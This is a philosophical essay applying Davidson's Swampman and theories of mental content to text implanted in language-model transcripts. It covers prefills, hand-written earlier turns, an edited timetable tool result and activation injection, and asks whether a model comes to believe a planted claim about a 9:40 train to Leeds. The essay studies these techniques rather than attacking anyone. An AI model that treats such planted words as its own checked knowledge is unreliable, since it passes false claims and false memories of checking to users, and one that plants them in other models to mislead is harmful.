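# Swampman and Historical Theories of Content Applied to Implanted Text in Language Models

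## Swampman, mental content and implanted text

Swampman is an imaginary being, an exact physical copy of a living man that comes into existence by accident and so has no past. The American philosopher Donald Davidson invented him in the 1980s, and philosophers have since used him to test theories of mental content, which try to explain what makes a thought be about one thing rather than another, or about anything at all. The copy behaves just as the original did. It thinks if thinking depends only on how a brain is arranged and what it does, but perhaps not if thinking depends on where the brain and its states came from.

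Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, raise a similar puzzle in practice. A model works from a transcript of the conversation that includes its own earlier replies. A developer can insert a sentence under the model's name that the model never produced, and the model will carry on from there. The sentence puts the model into some internal state, and it is not obvious whether that state is a belief, or what it is about.

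### Davidson's story

Davidson told the Swampman story in "Knowing One's Own Mind", his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association in March 1986, which was published the following year. *Retraction Watch*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces the passage. In the story, Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. His body breaks up into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree becomes a physical replica of him made of different molecules. The replica leaves the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and apparently goes on writing his philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference.

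Davidson held that the replica still differs from him. It does not recognise his friends, because "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". It seems to remember his house and know people's names, but it does not. The word "house" has no meaning when the replica says it, since on Davidson's view a word gets its meaning from the circumstances in which the speaker learned it, and the replica never learned it. He concluded that the replica means nothing by the sounds it makes and has no thoughts.

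Davidson meant the story as a more direct route to a conclusion Hilary Putnam had drawn in 1975. Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person here and a physical double there both say "water" but mean different liquids. Davidson took away the double's past instead of changing its surroundings. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking*, a critical article on the thought experiment, quotes his comparison that physical twins can differ in what they think, just as they can differ in whether they are sunburned. Red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though a lamp could leave the skin in exactly the same condition. Davidson held that having a thought, like having sunburn, depends partly on the past.

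The critical article rejects most of the story but finds something right in the refusal to say that Swampman recognises people. It adds that he seems fairly clearly to have false memories. This differs from Davidson's verdict, because a false memory is about something, such as buying a house that its owner never bought. If nothing in Swampman's head is about anything, he cannot misremember buying a house.

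### Content and attitude

The two verdicts are easy to confuse because "does Swampman remember his house?" combines several questions. One is whether a state has any content, meaning something it is about and something that would make it true. A belief that the train leaves at 9:40 has content, but a bruise doesn't, because nothing would make it true. Another question is which content a state has. In the Twin Earth case, both speakers plainly have thoughts, and the puzzle is which liquid each is thinking of.

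A person can hold different attitudes towards the same content. A traveller can believe that the train leaves at 9:40, fear it, suppose it for the sake of argument, or seem to remember reading it on a board. Believing it is roughly taking it to be true, and the belief shows in what the traveller infers and does. Remembering requires more, because in the ordinary sense of the word, someone remembers reading the board only if they did read it and the reading left a trace in them.

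Davidson's verdict on Swampman seems to combine two claims of very different strength. The first, that Swampman doesn't recognise or remember anybody, is easy to grant because both words require an earlier meeting. The second, that his word "house" means nothing, is much stronger and does not follow from the first. A person can accept that Swampman remembers nothing and still hold that he has many contentful mental states, though most of the autobiographical ones are false.

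The separation matters just as much for language models. An actor speaks lines that have definite content without believing them, and a model might stand in a similar relation to text that someone else inserted as the model's own words. Current-role functionalism holds that what a state now does determines both whether it is a belief and what its content is. On an etiological theory, by contrast, a state's content depends partly on the history of the state, or of the mechanism that produces or uses it.

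### How words get into a transcript

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, determine how it turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for each possible next token:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation on the longer sequence until the reply is complete. The weights do not change during this process, so anything that distinguishes one conversation from another must come in through the tokens.

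The same goes for the step from one reply to the next. OpenAI describes each request to its models as independent and stateless, so a developer who wants a conversation sends the earlier messages again with the new one, each labelled "user" or "assistant". OpenAI can also keep the conversation on its own servers, though it still bills the developer for all the earlier input at every turn. Providers save computation by storing intermediate results for the unchanged part of the transcript, but processing the same text again would give the same results. When a model reasons before it answers, the developer receives the reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the rest of the transcript.

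So the model receives its own last reply the same way it receives the user's question, as tokens after a label. The label doesn't guarantee that the model wrote those tokens. Implanted text is text in a transcript that its apparent author did not write. There are two common ways to insert it.

A prefill is the start of a reply that the developer writes and the model continues. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* illustrates it with a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant". The developer supplies the opening "The answer is (" and Claude adds "C". Anthropic's system returns only that letter, and the developer joins it to the opening, so anyone who reads the result later sees what looks like one sentence by one speaker.

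Providers differ over whether to allow prefilling. Anthropic accepts a prefill only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and it has retired Sonnet 4.5 and deprecated Opus 4.5 on its own platforms. Requests with a prefill fail on any later model. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers who switch to that model to remove prefilled turns, and Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists requests that end on a model turn among those that return an error. Other companies still offer prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* demonstrates it on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* also lets developers supply the reasoning that precedes the reply. Mistral's *Chat completions* lets them prefill only the reply. Huawei Cloud (2026), which hosts models, documents prefilling with a DeepSeek model as its example. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine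 controls the whole token sequence and can prefill it without a provider's permission.

With the newest models, developers can write or change earlier turns much more freely than they can prefill a reply. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. Its example includes a ready-made greeting in Claude's name and runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which rejects prefills. OpenAI's *Conversation state* has a code sample that constructs a past conversation by hand, using a knock-knock joke. Opus 5.5 accepts a sentence it would reject as the start of its reply, as long as a user message follows it.

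According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), on 1 September 2026 the company began rejecting requests to Claude Fable 5.1 if anything before a "thinking block", the encrypted record of Claude's reasoning, has changed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check also applies to several other models, for all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and for accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on the rest. It is meant to hinder distillation, in this case the unauthorised use of Claude's reasoning to train another model. If developers choose to have the affected blocks dropped, the altered history is accepted. The check protects records of reasoning but does not stop a developer from giving Claude words it never wrote.

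Activation injection changes a model's internal state, and with it the probabilities for the next token, without changing the transcript. As a model processes each token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher with access to these can add another list, a vector, partway through and let the computation continue. A common way to make the vector is to record the activations on texts about some topic, record them again on other texts, and take the difference.

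### The train to Leeds

Suppose a developer types "I checked the timetable. The train to Leeds leaves at 9:40" into an assistant turn, though nobody has checked anything.

The implanted words contain a claim about the world, which could be true by luck if it matches the actual trains. They also contain an apparent memory, since "I checked" presents the claim as the result of something the assistant did earlier. That part is false whether or not the claim is true. Finally, they contain a reference to a particular train, which is the hardest of the three to assess. Several trains may go to Leeds that morning. If the assistant had looked at the timetable, "the train to Leeds" would refer to the train on the line it had read, but it read no such line. If there is a 9:40, one might say that the phrase refers to it because the description fits. If the nearest departure is at 9:38, it is much less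 clear whether the sentence is a mistake about the 9:38 or is about no train at all.

The user then writes that she lives ten minutes from the station and asks when to leave. A model that answers "9:25" has used the implanted time as a premise. This is some evidence of its attitude to the claim, though an assistant helping with a short story might do the same calculation. The answer provides almost no evidence about which train, if any, the model's state is about.

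A single sentence can also contain both implanted words and the model's own. If the developer's prefill stops after "leaves at", the claim to have checked is implanted, but the model itself produces the time, 9:40.

### Five cases

The example comes in five versions.

1. Implanted text that the model would probably have written. The user says she thinks there is a 9:40 to Leeds and asks the assistant to confirm it. This particular model tends to agree with its users and would often have given just such a reply, but the developer writes it first.

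2. Implanted text that the model would hardly ever have written. The developer inserts the same two sentences in the middle of a lesson on French verbs, or straight after a turn in which the model explained that it cannot look up timetables.

3. An edited record. The model calls a timetable tool, an outside program whose output enters the transcript as a message of its own. The tool returns 9:14, somebody changes this to 9:40, and the model then writes the two sentences itself. Here a check did take place, and the apparent author of the implanted figure is the tool.

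4. Activation injection. The transcript mentions neither a time nor a check. A researcher adds a vector that makes the model answer as though it had looked up a 9:40 train.

5. The chance-built model. This is an imaginary network whose weights match those of a trained model, number for number, by accident. No training lies behind them. Given the same transcript, it assigns the same probabilities to the next token as its trained double.

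Cases 1 and 2 differ in degree. The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so even an unremarkable passage has a low probability. If a reply has fifteen tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the reply has a probability of 0.8^15, or about 3.5 per cent. "Would probably have written" therefore cannot mean that this exact string was more likely than not. A more useful test is to run the model many times from the same point and count the replies with the same meaning. Such replies are common in case 1 and almost never appear in case 2. Experiments would be needed to establish whether the model can detect that the words are not its own.

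All five cases resemble Swampman in that something has the wrong origin, but his case is more extreme. The American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan points out in *On Swampkinds* that he lacks two histories. He has no evolutionary past, so natural selection never shaped his brain for anything, and he has no personal past, so he never learned about anything by dealing with it. She compares him with a man who thinks of his wife in the normal way. That man has both histories, as well as the inner wiring and the dispositions to respond to his wife and act on her. Swampman begins with only the wiring and whatever dispositions come with it.

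In cases 1 to 4 the model was trained. Training is a real history, whichever of Millikan's two histories it resembles more, and it explains why the model responds to "9:40" and "Leeds" as it does. The implanted item usually has a history too. A developer who speaks English chose the words, and a researcher computed the vector from a trained model's activations. These cases resemble a man with an ordinary life who wakes up with a single planted memory. Millikan considers a stranger patient, whose neural connections all came from severe electric shocks, but even he has an evolutionary history, and only the chance-built model has no formative history of any kind.

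A copied language model is in one respect a cleaner example than Swampman. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking* objects that a copy made at a single instant leaves out too much. A living body is always in the middle of something, and the replica appears in a different part of the swamp from the man it copies, so it might well emerge insane, and everyone would notice. This objection has little force against a network, because between tokens the weights and the transcript determine the probabilities for the next one, and both are finite lists that can be copied exactly.

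The parallel with Swampman holds only if the transcript is also part of the accident. A person who types a question to the chance-built model gives it words that already have a history, and the model then begins to acquire a history itself, as Swampman did when he met Davidson's friends.

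## The view that a state's present role makes it a belief

Current-role functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its present role, roughly as a rock that holds a door open is a doorstop whether someone quarried it for that purpose or it rolled down a hill. On this view, the chance-built model can have beliefs despite its lack of a past, provided its states have the right causes, effects and links to one another.

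### Defining a belief by its role

The philosopher David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gave the idea a precise form. He begins with a detective explaining a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners haven't been told who X, Y and Z are, but they understand the letters to stand for whoever did these things. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them all, and no other three people did, then X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

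Lewis suggests that words such as "belief" and "desire" work as if somebody had introduced them through a story like this. The story consists of platitudes about how mental states relate to what people perceive, to what they do and to one another. One might be that a person who wants to catch a train, and believes that it leaves at 9:40, tends to set out before 9:40. Join all the platitudes into one long statement T and replace the names of the mental states with variables. If there were only two such states, the definition would be:

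belief, desire = the one pair of states (x, y) for which T(x, y) is true

The definition isn't circular, even though it explains belief partly through desire and desire partly through belief, because the rest of T describes stimuli, behaviour and causes. A state's functional role is its position in T, and any state that occupies the position of belief is a belief.

T can include the usual causes of beliefs, such as looking at a departure board. But a role concerns what typically happens with states of a given type, so a single state of that type can be a belief even if its origin is unusual. If a blow to the head put a man in the state that typically plays the role of believing there is a 9:40 departure, he would have that belief.

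A state can also count as a belief if it comes close enough to filling a belief's role. Similarly, if the detective puts Y in the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the listeners still know whom he means. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, leaves open what the state consists of. It might be neural activity, currents on a silicon chip or activity in an enormous assemblage of beer cans. Language models need both allowances, since they have no neurons and don't do some of the things that beliefs lead people to do, such as walking to a station.

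Lewis also warns against assuming that beliefs come one at a time. If a mind represents the world as a map does, any piece of the map that shows one suburb lying east of another will also show other things, such as their shapes or the border between them. An implanted sentence is easy to pick out in a transcript, but the state it causes in a model may not be separable from the rest of what the model represents. A functionalist could then ask only whether the model's whole picture of the morning includes a 9:40 train.

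### Narrow and wide roles

A state's narrow role consists of its links to the system's inputs, outputs and other internal states. Its wide role also includes its links to things outside the system. In a chatbot, the state that "9:40" causes has a narrow role that begins and ends with tokens. When the user asks what time to leave, the state raises the probability of "9:25". Its wide role also includes its links to the timetable, the passenger and the train.

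Philosophers draw a matching distinction for content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* defines content as narrow if having a state with that content depends only on the subject's intrinsic properties, and as wide otherwise. When Putnam's two speakers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, say "water", they share narrow content but differ in wide content.

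Lewis thinks philosophers have made too much of wide content. A double on Twin Earth may be thinking of a different liquid, but he too believes that square pegs don't fit round holes. Lewis also considers a brain in a bottle, living in a computer simulation, and a duplicate that has just formed by chance. He grants that the brain shares no wide beliefs with its ordinary counterpart and that the duplicate has no wide beliefs at all. But he insists that in some good sense both are the ordinary person's "mental twins", and that all three share narrow content.

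Narrow content can still concern the outside world, because it can take the form of a description. Stalnaker explains in *Lewis on Intentionality* that, for Lewis, such a description can mention the name itself. "Socrates" might mean "the person whose doings explain how I and others use the name 'Socrates'". Swampman could think of Socrates under a description like that, since the people around him use the name and their use traces back to Socrates. But if Swampman thought of "the house I bought", the description would pick out nothing, because he never bought one.

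### Error without history

Beliefs can be false, so a theory of content has to explain how a state can be about a 9:40 train on a morning when there isn't one. Etiological theorists appeal to the job for which selection or learning favoured the state or the mechanism that produces it. Functionalists try to explain this by the state's present role.

Conceptual-role semantics is the view that a state gets its content from the inferences it takes part in. A symbol means "and" if a thinker who accepts two sentences joined by it will accept each separately, and one who accepts each separately will accept them joined. A state is the thought that the train leaves at 9:40 if it leads a thinker who also believes the station is ten minutes away to conclude that 9:30 is the latest time to set out, and if the thinker drops it on learning that the first train is at noon. The thought is false if no such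 train leaves. Putnam's two speakers draw the same inferences about "water" but mean different liquids, so a defender of this view must either accept only narrow content or add some links to the surroundings.

Success semantics ties content to action. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, attributes it to Ramsey in 1927 and Whyte in 1990. Its definitions of truth and satisfaction don't mention the past. On this account, a belief is true in the circumstances in which the actions it prompts will satisfy the agent's desires, and false otherwise. The outcome that satisfies a desire is the one that typically results from it and ends it.

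A single action usually doesn't determine a belief's content. The user who sets out at 9:25 reaches the station at 9:35 and catches her train whether it leaves at 9:38 or at 9:40. Telling these contents apart requires looking at other actions the same belief would prompt. A passenger with the same belief who can't reach the platform before 9:39 would still run for the train, and she would catch it only if it left at 9:40. So the belief's truth condition has to be whatever all these actions need to succeed, assuming the agent's other beliefs are true. Because of that assumption, the theory must fix the truth conditions of many beliefs together, much as Lewis defines belief and desire together.

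Success semantics also assumes an agent with desires. The model's answer serves the user's desire to catch a train, but whether the model has any desires of its own is an open question.

Non-etiological teleosemanticists keep the idea of biological function but don't define it by a trait's history. Papineau names Abrams and Nanay, who take a function to be a contribution to the organism's present flourishing. *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (Nanay 2014) defines function using possible worlds, or ways things might have gone. A trait has the function of doing F if some relatively close possible world in which it does F, and thereby adds to the organism's fitness, is closer to the actual world than any in which it does F without that benefit. The actual world is excluded from the comparison. A heart that skips a beat still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping would help its owner.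 Swampman's heart has that function for the same reason. A mental state represents something if its function is to carry information about that thing, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so.

Nanay makes function depend on the individual heart alone, mainly to avoid a circularity in the etiological account that has nothing to do with Swampman. On that account, a heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did. This requires a way to tell which things are hearts, and the most plausible way is to say that hearts are the things with the function of pumping blood, which makes the definition circular.

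His version is of limited use for implanted text. He restricts it to states that directly guide bodily action, such as those that set how wide a hand opens as it reaches for a cup, and he excludes beliefs. The definition also requires an organism with fitness, which a language model doesn't have. He accepts that the explanatory context affects which worlds count as relatively close, so two people who want to explain different things might assign the same trait different functions.

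### The duplicate argument

Although Papineau defends the historical view, he states the case against it strongly. A frog's eye sends a signal to its brain, and the frog shoots out its tongue. Anyone who knows that the signal represents an insect at a certain spot can predict when the tongue will shoot out and when it will catch something. That pattern exists in today's frogs, and their ancestry adds nothing to it. A functionalist can accept that natural selection gave frogs such signals, but treat it as a cause of representation instead of part of what representation is.

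The Swampman case provides an argument for this view. Swampman's internal states match Davidson's, so his dispositions match too, and those states do for him whatever beliefs did for Davidson, such as getting him out of the water and onto the dry bank. If that role is enough to make Davidson's states beliefs, it is enough for Swampman's, and since Swampman has no history, beliefs don't require one. Papineau finds it odd, at first sight, to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water. He sees more room for doubt about whether Swampman can think about particular things, such as Papineau's wife or Nelson's Column.

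A historical theorist will agree that Swampman's dispositions match Davidson's but deny that such dispositions are enough for anyone to have thoughts. So the argument depends on the judgement that a being who reasons and plans exactly as Davidson did must have thoughts. That judgement is hard to give up. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, a talk defending the view that Swampman has thoughts, points out that it would be hard to deny that anyone could hold him responsible for what he does.

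In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau tries to answer two objections to teleosemantics from David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. In the first, they distinguish content as everyday thinking picks it out from content as selection fixes it, and ask why the everyday kind should need the other. Some teleosemanticists say that only selection can single out one truth condition from the many possible causes of a belief. The two reply that ordinary people assign each other's beliefs the right truth conditions without any biology. Other teleosemanticists say that selection explains why beliefs ought to be true, but Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson answer that biology deals in facts and can't supply an "ought". Papineau accepts both replies but thinks they count only against weak arguments for teleosemantics.

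The other objection concerns brain implants. Suppose surgeons can fit a silicon implant that restores a patient's lost ability to form certain beliefs. The patient would care whether the implant worked, and it would be absurd to complain that it lacked the right history of natural selection. A teleosemanticist might answer that the implant gets its history from the technician who designed it. So Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagine a replica that forms overnight from stray molecules in the laboratory and that the surgeons fit by accident. The patient still seems to have nothing to complain about. Papineau replies that people care about the role, and that in the actual world the states that fill it are ones with a selection history.

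The implant, like a single planted memory, is closer to implanted text than Swampman is. The developer's sentence about the 9:40 resembles the implant, which was also designed. The overnight replica would be more like a sentence that a disk fault wrote into the transcript by accident.

Daniel Dennett, who published a two-page reply on Swampman in 1996, long defended a related view, based more on patterns in present behaviour than on internal machinery. Roughly, a system has beliefs if an observer can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Swampman meets that condition as well as Davidson did. A Lewis-style functionalist might disagree with Dennett about a machine that behaves normally but has very strange insides, but they have no such reason to disagree about Swampman, whose insides are exactly like Davidson's.

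### Sampled words and supplied words

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for states with such roles in language models. One example is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program that read the model's activations could tell whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A researcher can change the activations for a square and see whether the model's next move changes to match. This tests narrow role directly, because it shows whether the model uses the information about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein say that belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they found the evidence on those inconclusive.

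We can work out when two runs of a model will leave the same state, whatever roles its states turn out to have. Most language models are causal transformers, where "causal" means that the computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. The model gives each token a starting list of numbers, which each layer then updates.

Write x1, ..., xt for the first t tokens, W for the weights, and h_k(t) for the list at position t after layer k. The starting list depends only on the token, its position and the weights:

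h_0(t) = e(xt, t; W)

Each layer then computes a new list from the previous layer's lists up to the same position:

h_k(t) = g_k(h_(k−1)(1), ..., h_(k−1)(t); W)

If every list in one layer depends only on the weights and on the tokens up to its own position, the same must hold in the next layer. It holds at the start, so it holds all the way up. The model's whole state at position t is therefore

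h(t) = f(x1, ..., xt; W)

The formula has no term for how a token got into the text. Suppose "9:40" is a single token. In one run the software samples it, and in another a developer types it after exactly the same tokens. Both runs give f the same inputs, so they produce the same state and the same probabilities for every possible continuation. The only difference is a random draw in the sampling software, outside the network, and that draw leaves no trace except the token.

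The model might still register that "9:40" was an improbable word, because its state just before the word determines the word's probability. But that earlier state is also the same in both runs. If the software samples an improbable word, the model ends up in the same state as if a developer had typed it.

A functionalist concludes that if the sampled word leaves the model with a belief, the supplied word leaves it with the same belief. An etiological theorist can accept the mathematics showing that the two states are identical and still say that they differ in content, as Davidson said of himself and his replica.

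### Where the states come apart

Computers round their results, so the way they group additions can change the total. In arithmetic that keeps three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server may group additions differently when it processes a supplied passage all at once than when it generates the same passage token by token. The resulting states can differ slightly, and where two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the software picks. It would be strange to make belief depend on this, and functionalists don't have to, because the states' roles remain nearly the same.

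Two transcripts can also contain the same text but different tokens. A model might write "9:40" as "9", ":" and "40", while the software that prepares a developer's text divides it into "9:" and "40". The inputs to f then differ. The states may well have very similar roles, but the derivation no longer guarantees this, so it needs to be tested.

Missing reasoning makes a larger difference. If a model reasons for several hundred tokens before it writes "The train to Leeds leaves at 9:40", its state at the end of that sentence also depends on the reasoning. If the developer removes the reasoning before the next turn, the model ends up in the same state as if the developer had invented the sentence. If the reasoning stays in, the two cases produce different states, because only the genuine sentence comes with reasoning.

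The formula doesn't cover activation injection at all. At the layer where the researcher intervenes, the state becomes

h'(t) = h(t) + v

where v is the added vector. There may be no text that would have put the model into that state. The effect may also be short-lived. If the system discards its stored results and computes the conversation again from the text alone, the injected vector is gone, and only the words it led the model to write remain.

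### Can present dispositions fix reference?

The derivation concerns narrow roles, which do not determine which train or liquid a state is about. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* quotes Jerry Fodor's answer that Swampman means water by "water" because water is what would cause him to use the word in nearby possible worlds. Millikan argues that wide dispositions cannot determine what a state is about.

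She starts with Swampman's actual encounters with things. These can't fix what he refers to, because he may have a thought about molybdenum that he never uses, and he will make mistakes. If he sees his wife's sister Elise in the garden and takes her for his wife, a theory based on actual encounters would make Elise part of what "my wife" means. So the theory has to include encounters he could have had, and then it needs a rule for which ones count. The rule must cover cases where his wife wears a disguise designed to fool him, where the lookalike who lives in Australia moves to Berkeley, and where he has glasses, a telescope or an electron microscope. He could also visit Disneyland, where the mechanical rabbits would make him think "rabbit" with no rabbit present.

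Millikan rejects the natural answer that only normal conditions count, because "normal" means nothing without a reference class. The reference class can't be people in general, since each person's abilities have been tuned by their own experience. Millikan, for example, can tell a viola from a violin at close range but not by sight from thirty feet. For Davidson, one could look back at the conditions in which he acquired a concept, but Swampman acquired none of his concepts. She concludes that without history, wide dispositions place no limits on reference at all.

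Functionalists can reply that this argument would count against all talk of dispositions, which always involves choosing which possibilities count. A glass is fragile even though it wouldn't break if packed in foam, and nobody has an exact rule for which packaging to ignore. Lewis expects everyday mental terms to have vague boundaries, but a vague boundary still excludes a great deal. Historical theorists need dispositions too. In an example from *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, everything magenta on Earth owes its colour to one surface texture, while on another planet a different texture produces the same colour. Past uses of "magenta" on Earth fit both the colour and Earth's texture, but the word covers the other planet's magenta things because people are disposed to apply it to them.

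The same talk suggests a compromise in which past use outweighs present dispositions when the two conflict. Swampman has no past use, so nothing overrides his dispositions. He will go on to apply "water" to water, and an interpreter can count that future use as evidence of what he means now.

This reply seems good for general words such as "water" and "toaster", but much weaker for particular individuals. The talk describes a second Swampman, on an uninhabited planet 20,000 years ago, who might think about toasters but could not think about Memphis. Lewis's concession about wide content and Papineau's doubt about Nelson's Column support the same distinction. If the train to Leeds is supposed to be the one listed in the line that the assistant read, and there was no such line, no present disposition can supply it. The functionalist can still say that the model represents a train leaving at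 9:40, under a description that may or may not fit any actual train.

### The functionalist verdicts

All of these verdicts assume that the state plays a belief's role, which has to be tested by experiment. The model would have to use 9:40 as a premise in answering different questions and stop using it when given good evidence against it. Repeating the figure or continuing a story would not be enough.

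In case 1, the model would probably have written the words anyway. If writing them itself would have led it to believe that the train leaves at 9:40, then it believes this when the words are implanted. It may also falsely believe that it checked the timetable.

In case 2, the model would hardly ever have written the words, but on this view their improbability doesn't stop the resulting state from being a belief. The surrounding text is different, though, so the state is different too, and it may lead the model to correct the claim or ignore it, in which case the model doesn't believe it. The model does believe the claim if the state leads it to plan the user's morning around a 9:40 train.

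The edited tool result in case 3 leaves the model in exactly the state that a genuine result of 9:40 would have. The functionalist therefore says that the model believes the train leaves at 9:40, and that this belief is false if the 9:14 is the only train. The functionalist would say the same if the 9:40 came from an honest misprint in the timetable.

Activation injection (case 4) needs its own test because it may produce a state that no text could. If the vector makes the model work out departure times, answer questions about connections and reject a claim that the train leaves at noon, the state is a belief despite its origin. If the vector only makes the model more likely to write "9:40", the state is more like a tic than a belief.

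In case 5 the chance-built model has the same W as its trained double, and so the same states. On most functionalist views it therefore has the same beliefs as the double, at least in narrow content. For Lewis, though, narrow content depends on the roles that states typically play in things of the same kind, so exact duplicates are certain to share it only if they also belong to the same kind and are subject to the same laws of nature. The model and its double share their narrow beliefs if a network's kind depends on its structure, but Lewis's principle doesn't guarantee this if kind depends on descent, as Millikan thinks it does for human beings.

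## The view that selection history fixes content

Teleosemanticists agree with functionalists that beliefs guide action, but they think describing a state's present role leaves out what the state is supposed to do. A heart that stops has failed because its function is to pump blood. Teleosemanticists hold that a false belief fails in a similar way, and in the standard version of their theory, these functions come from past selection.

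### Why a cause is not enough

The simplest way to connect a mental state with the world is to make it about whatever causes it:

R represents C if and only if Cs cause Rs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If a mental state is about whatever causes it, this person's state is about crumpled paper as well as cats. But then the person hasn't made a mistake, since a state that means "cat or crumpled paper" is true of crumpled paper. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake, so the rule makes error impossible.

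The rule also fails even when no one has made a mistake. For example, a friend's story about his childhood dog can cause a man to think about a cat he once owned.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from a stricter link, which he called indication. Given suitable background conditions, R indicates C if P(C | R) = 1. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, it rings only when someone is there. In Dretske's example, once people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels ring them, a ring no longer indicates a visitor. Because the probability must be 1, R can't indicate C when C is false, though a person can believe C when it is false.

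A looser link allows exceptions but fits too many candidate contents. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) uses correlations as one ingredient of content, and for these R only has to change the probability of C. The glimpse in the street makes it more likely that a cat is there, but also that some cat-sized rubbish is there and that a certain pattern of light has reached the eye. Something else has to determine which of these the state is about.

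A theory that counts only the causes that operate in good conditions needs a definition of "good" other than "such that only cats cause the state". Teleosemanticists can say that conditions are good when the perceptual system is doing its job, and they explain that job as what the system was selected to do.

### Functions that come from selection

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping explains why there are hearts. On the etiological definition, an item's function is the effect for which selection favoured it or earlier items of its type.

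Larry Wright gave an early version in the 1970s. The function of X is Z, he proposed, if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. He later accepted a counterexample. A man grips a live pole, the current runs through him, and the current stops him from letting go. His grip is there because it lets the current through, but that is hardly its function. Karen Neander's definition of 1991, which covers the parts of organisms, avoids the problem by requiring natural selection. In outline, an organ has the function of doing Z if:

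1. organs of that type did Z in the organism's ancestors;
2. doing Z added to those ancestors' inclusive fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes; and
3. natural selection favoured the genes behind the organ as a result.

On this view, an organ can have the function of doing Z even if it can't do Z now. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we can call the gland faulty. If its function were just what it is now disposed to do, it could never be faulty. Functionalists can partly avoid this problem by appealing to what is typical of a kind, as Lewis did, but only partly, because members of a kind may rarely perform their function. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, although fertilising eggs is their function.

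Neander and Alexander Rosenberg have also answered Nanay's charge that the etiological definition is circular. They determine whether a wing's function is flight, without needing to know its function in advance, by tracing its line of descent and marking where selection for flight started and stopped. An emu's wing comes after selection for flight had stopped, so flight is no longer its function.

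### Signals and their users

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Papineau uses the calls to explain Millikan's distinction between a signal's producer (the monkey that calls) and its consumer (a monkey that hears the call). The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, as when a monkey's visual system produces signals that its motor system consumes.

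Suppose the consumer responds to a signal R with behaviour B, and its function is to achieve E. Then:

R means C if C is the condition under which B achieves E

For the eagle call, B is looking up and E is avoiding capture. Looking up helps a monkey avoid capture only when there is an eagle, so the call means that there is an eagle. The hearer doesn't have to think about eagles first. If it did, the theory would explain the call's content by the content of a thought, and would then have to explain the thought's content.

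The schema doesn't include what causes the signal. Papineau imagines that the monkeys are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. Suppose that 95 calls in 100 are false alarms, that looking up lowers a monkey's fitness by 1 unit, and that missing an eagle lowers it by 1,000. Responding to all 100 calls loses 100 units and saves 5,000. Selection favours looking up only because eagles set off the other five calls. So the call means "eagle", and the 95 calls set off by other things are false.

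A false state can also lead to success by luck. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey heads for a stream that has dried up and happens on a pool halfway there. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief hasn't performed its own function, which was to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

### The frog and the speck of dirt

The same schema applies inside a single frog. When something small and dark moves past, the frog's visual system (the producer) sends a signal R to the system that controls its tongue (the consumer). The consumer then does B, which is to shoot the tongue towards a particular place. If E is catching a flying insect, B achieves E only when there is an insect at that place, so R means that there is an insect there.

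Now a speck of dirt blows past. The frog's visual system sends R, its tongue shoots out and it catches the dirt. R and B are the same as before and nothing in the frog is broken, but R is false because there is no insect.

Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish insects from small, dark, moving things. If nearly all such things in the frog's habitat were insects, snapping at small, dark, moving things was as useful as snapping at insects. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, as the heart shows, and catching dirt never helped a frog. But this reply doesn't settle what the frog's signal represents, because a whole chain of events helped. The frog's eye responded to something small, dark and moving, the frog caught and swallowed an insect, nutrients reached its blood, and it lived to breed. Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of this chain gives the signal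 its content.

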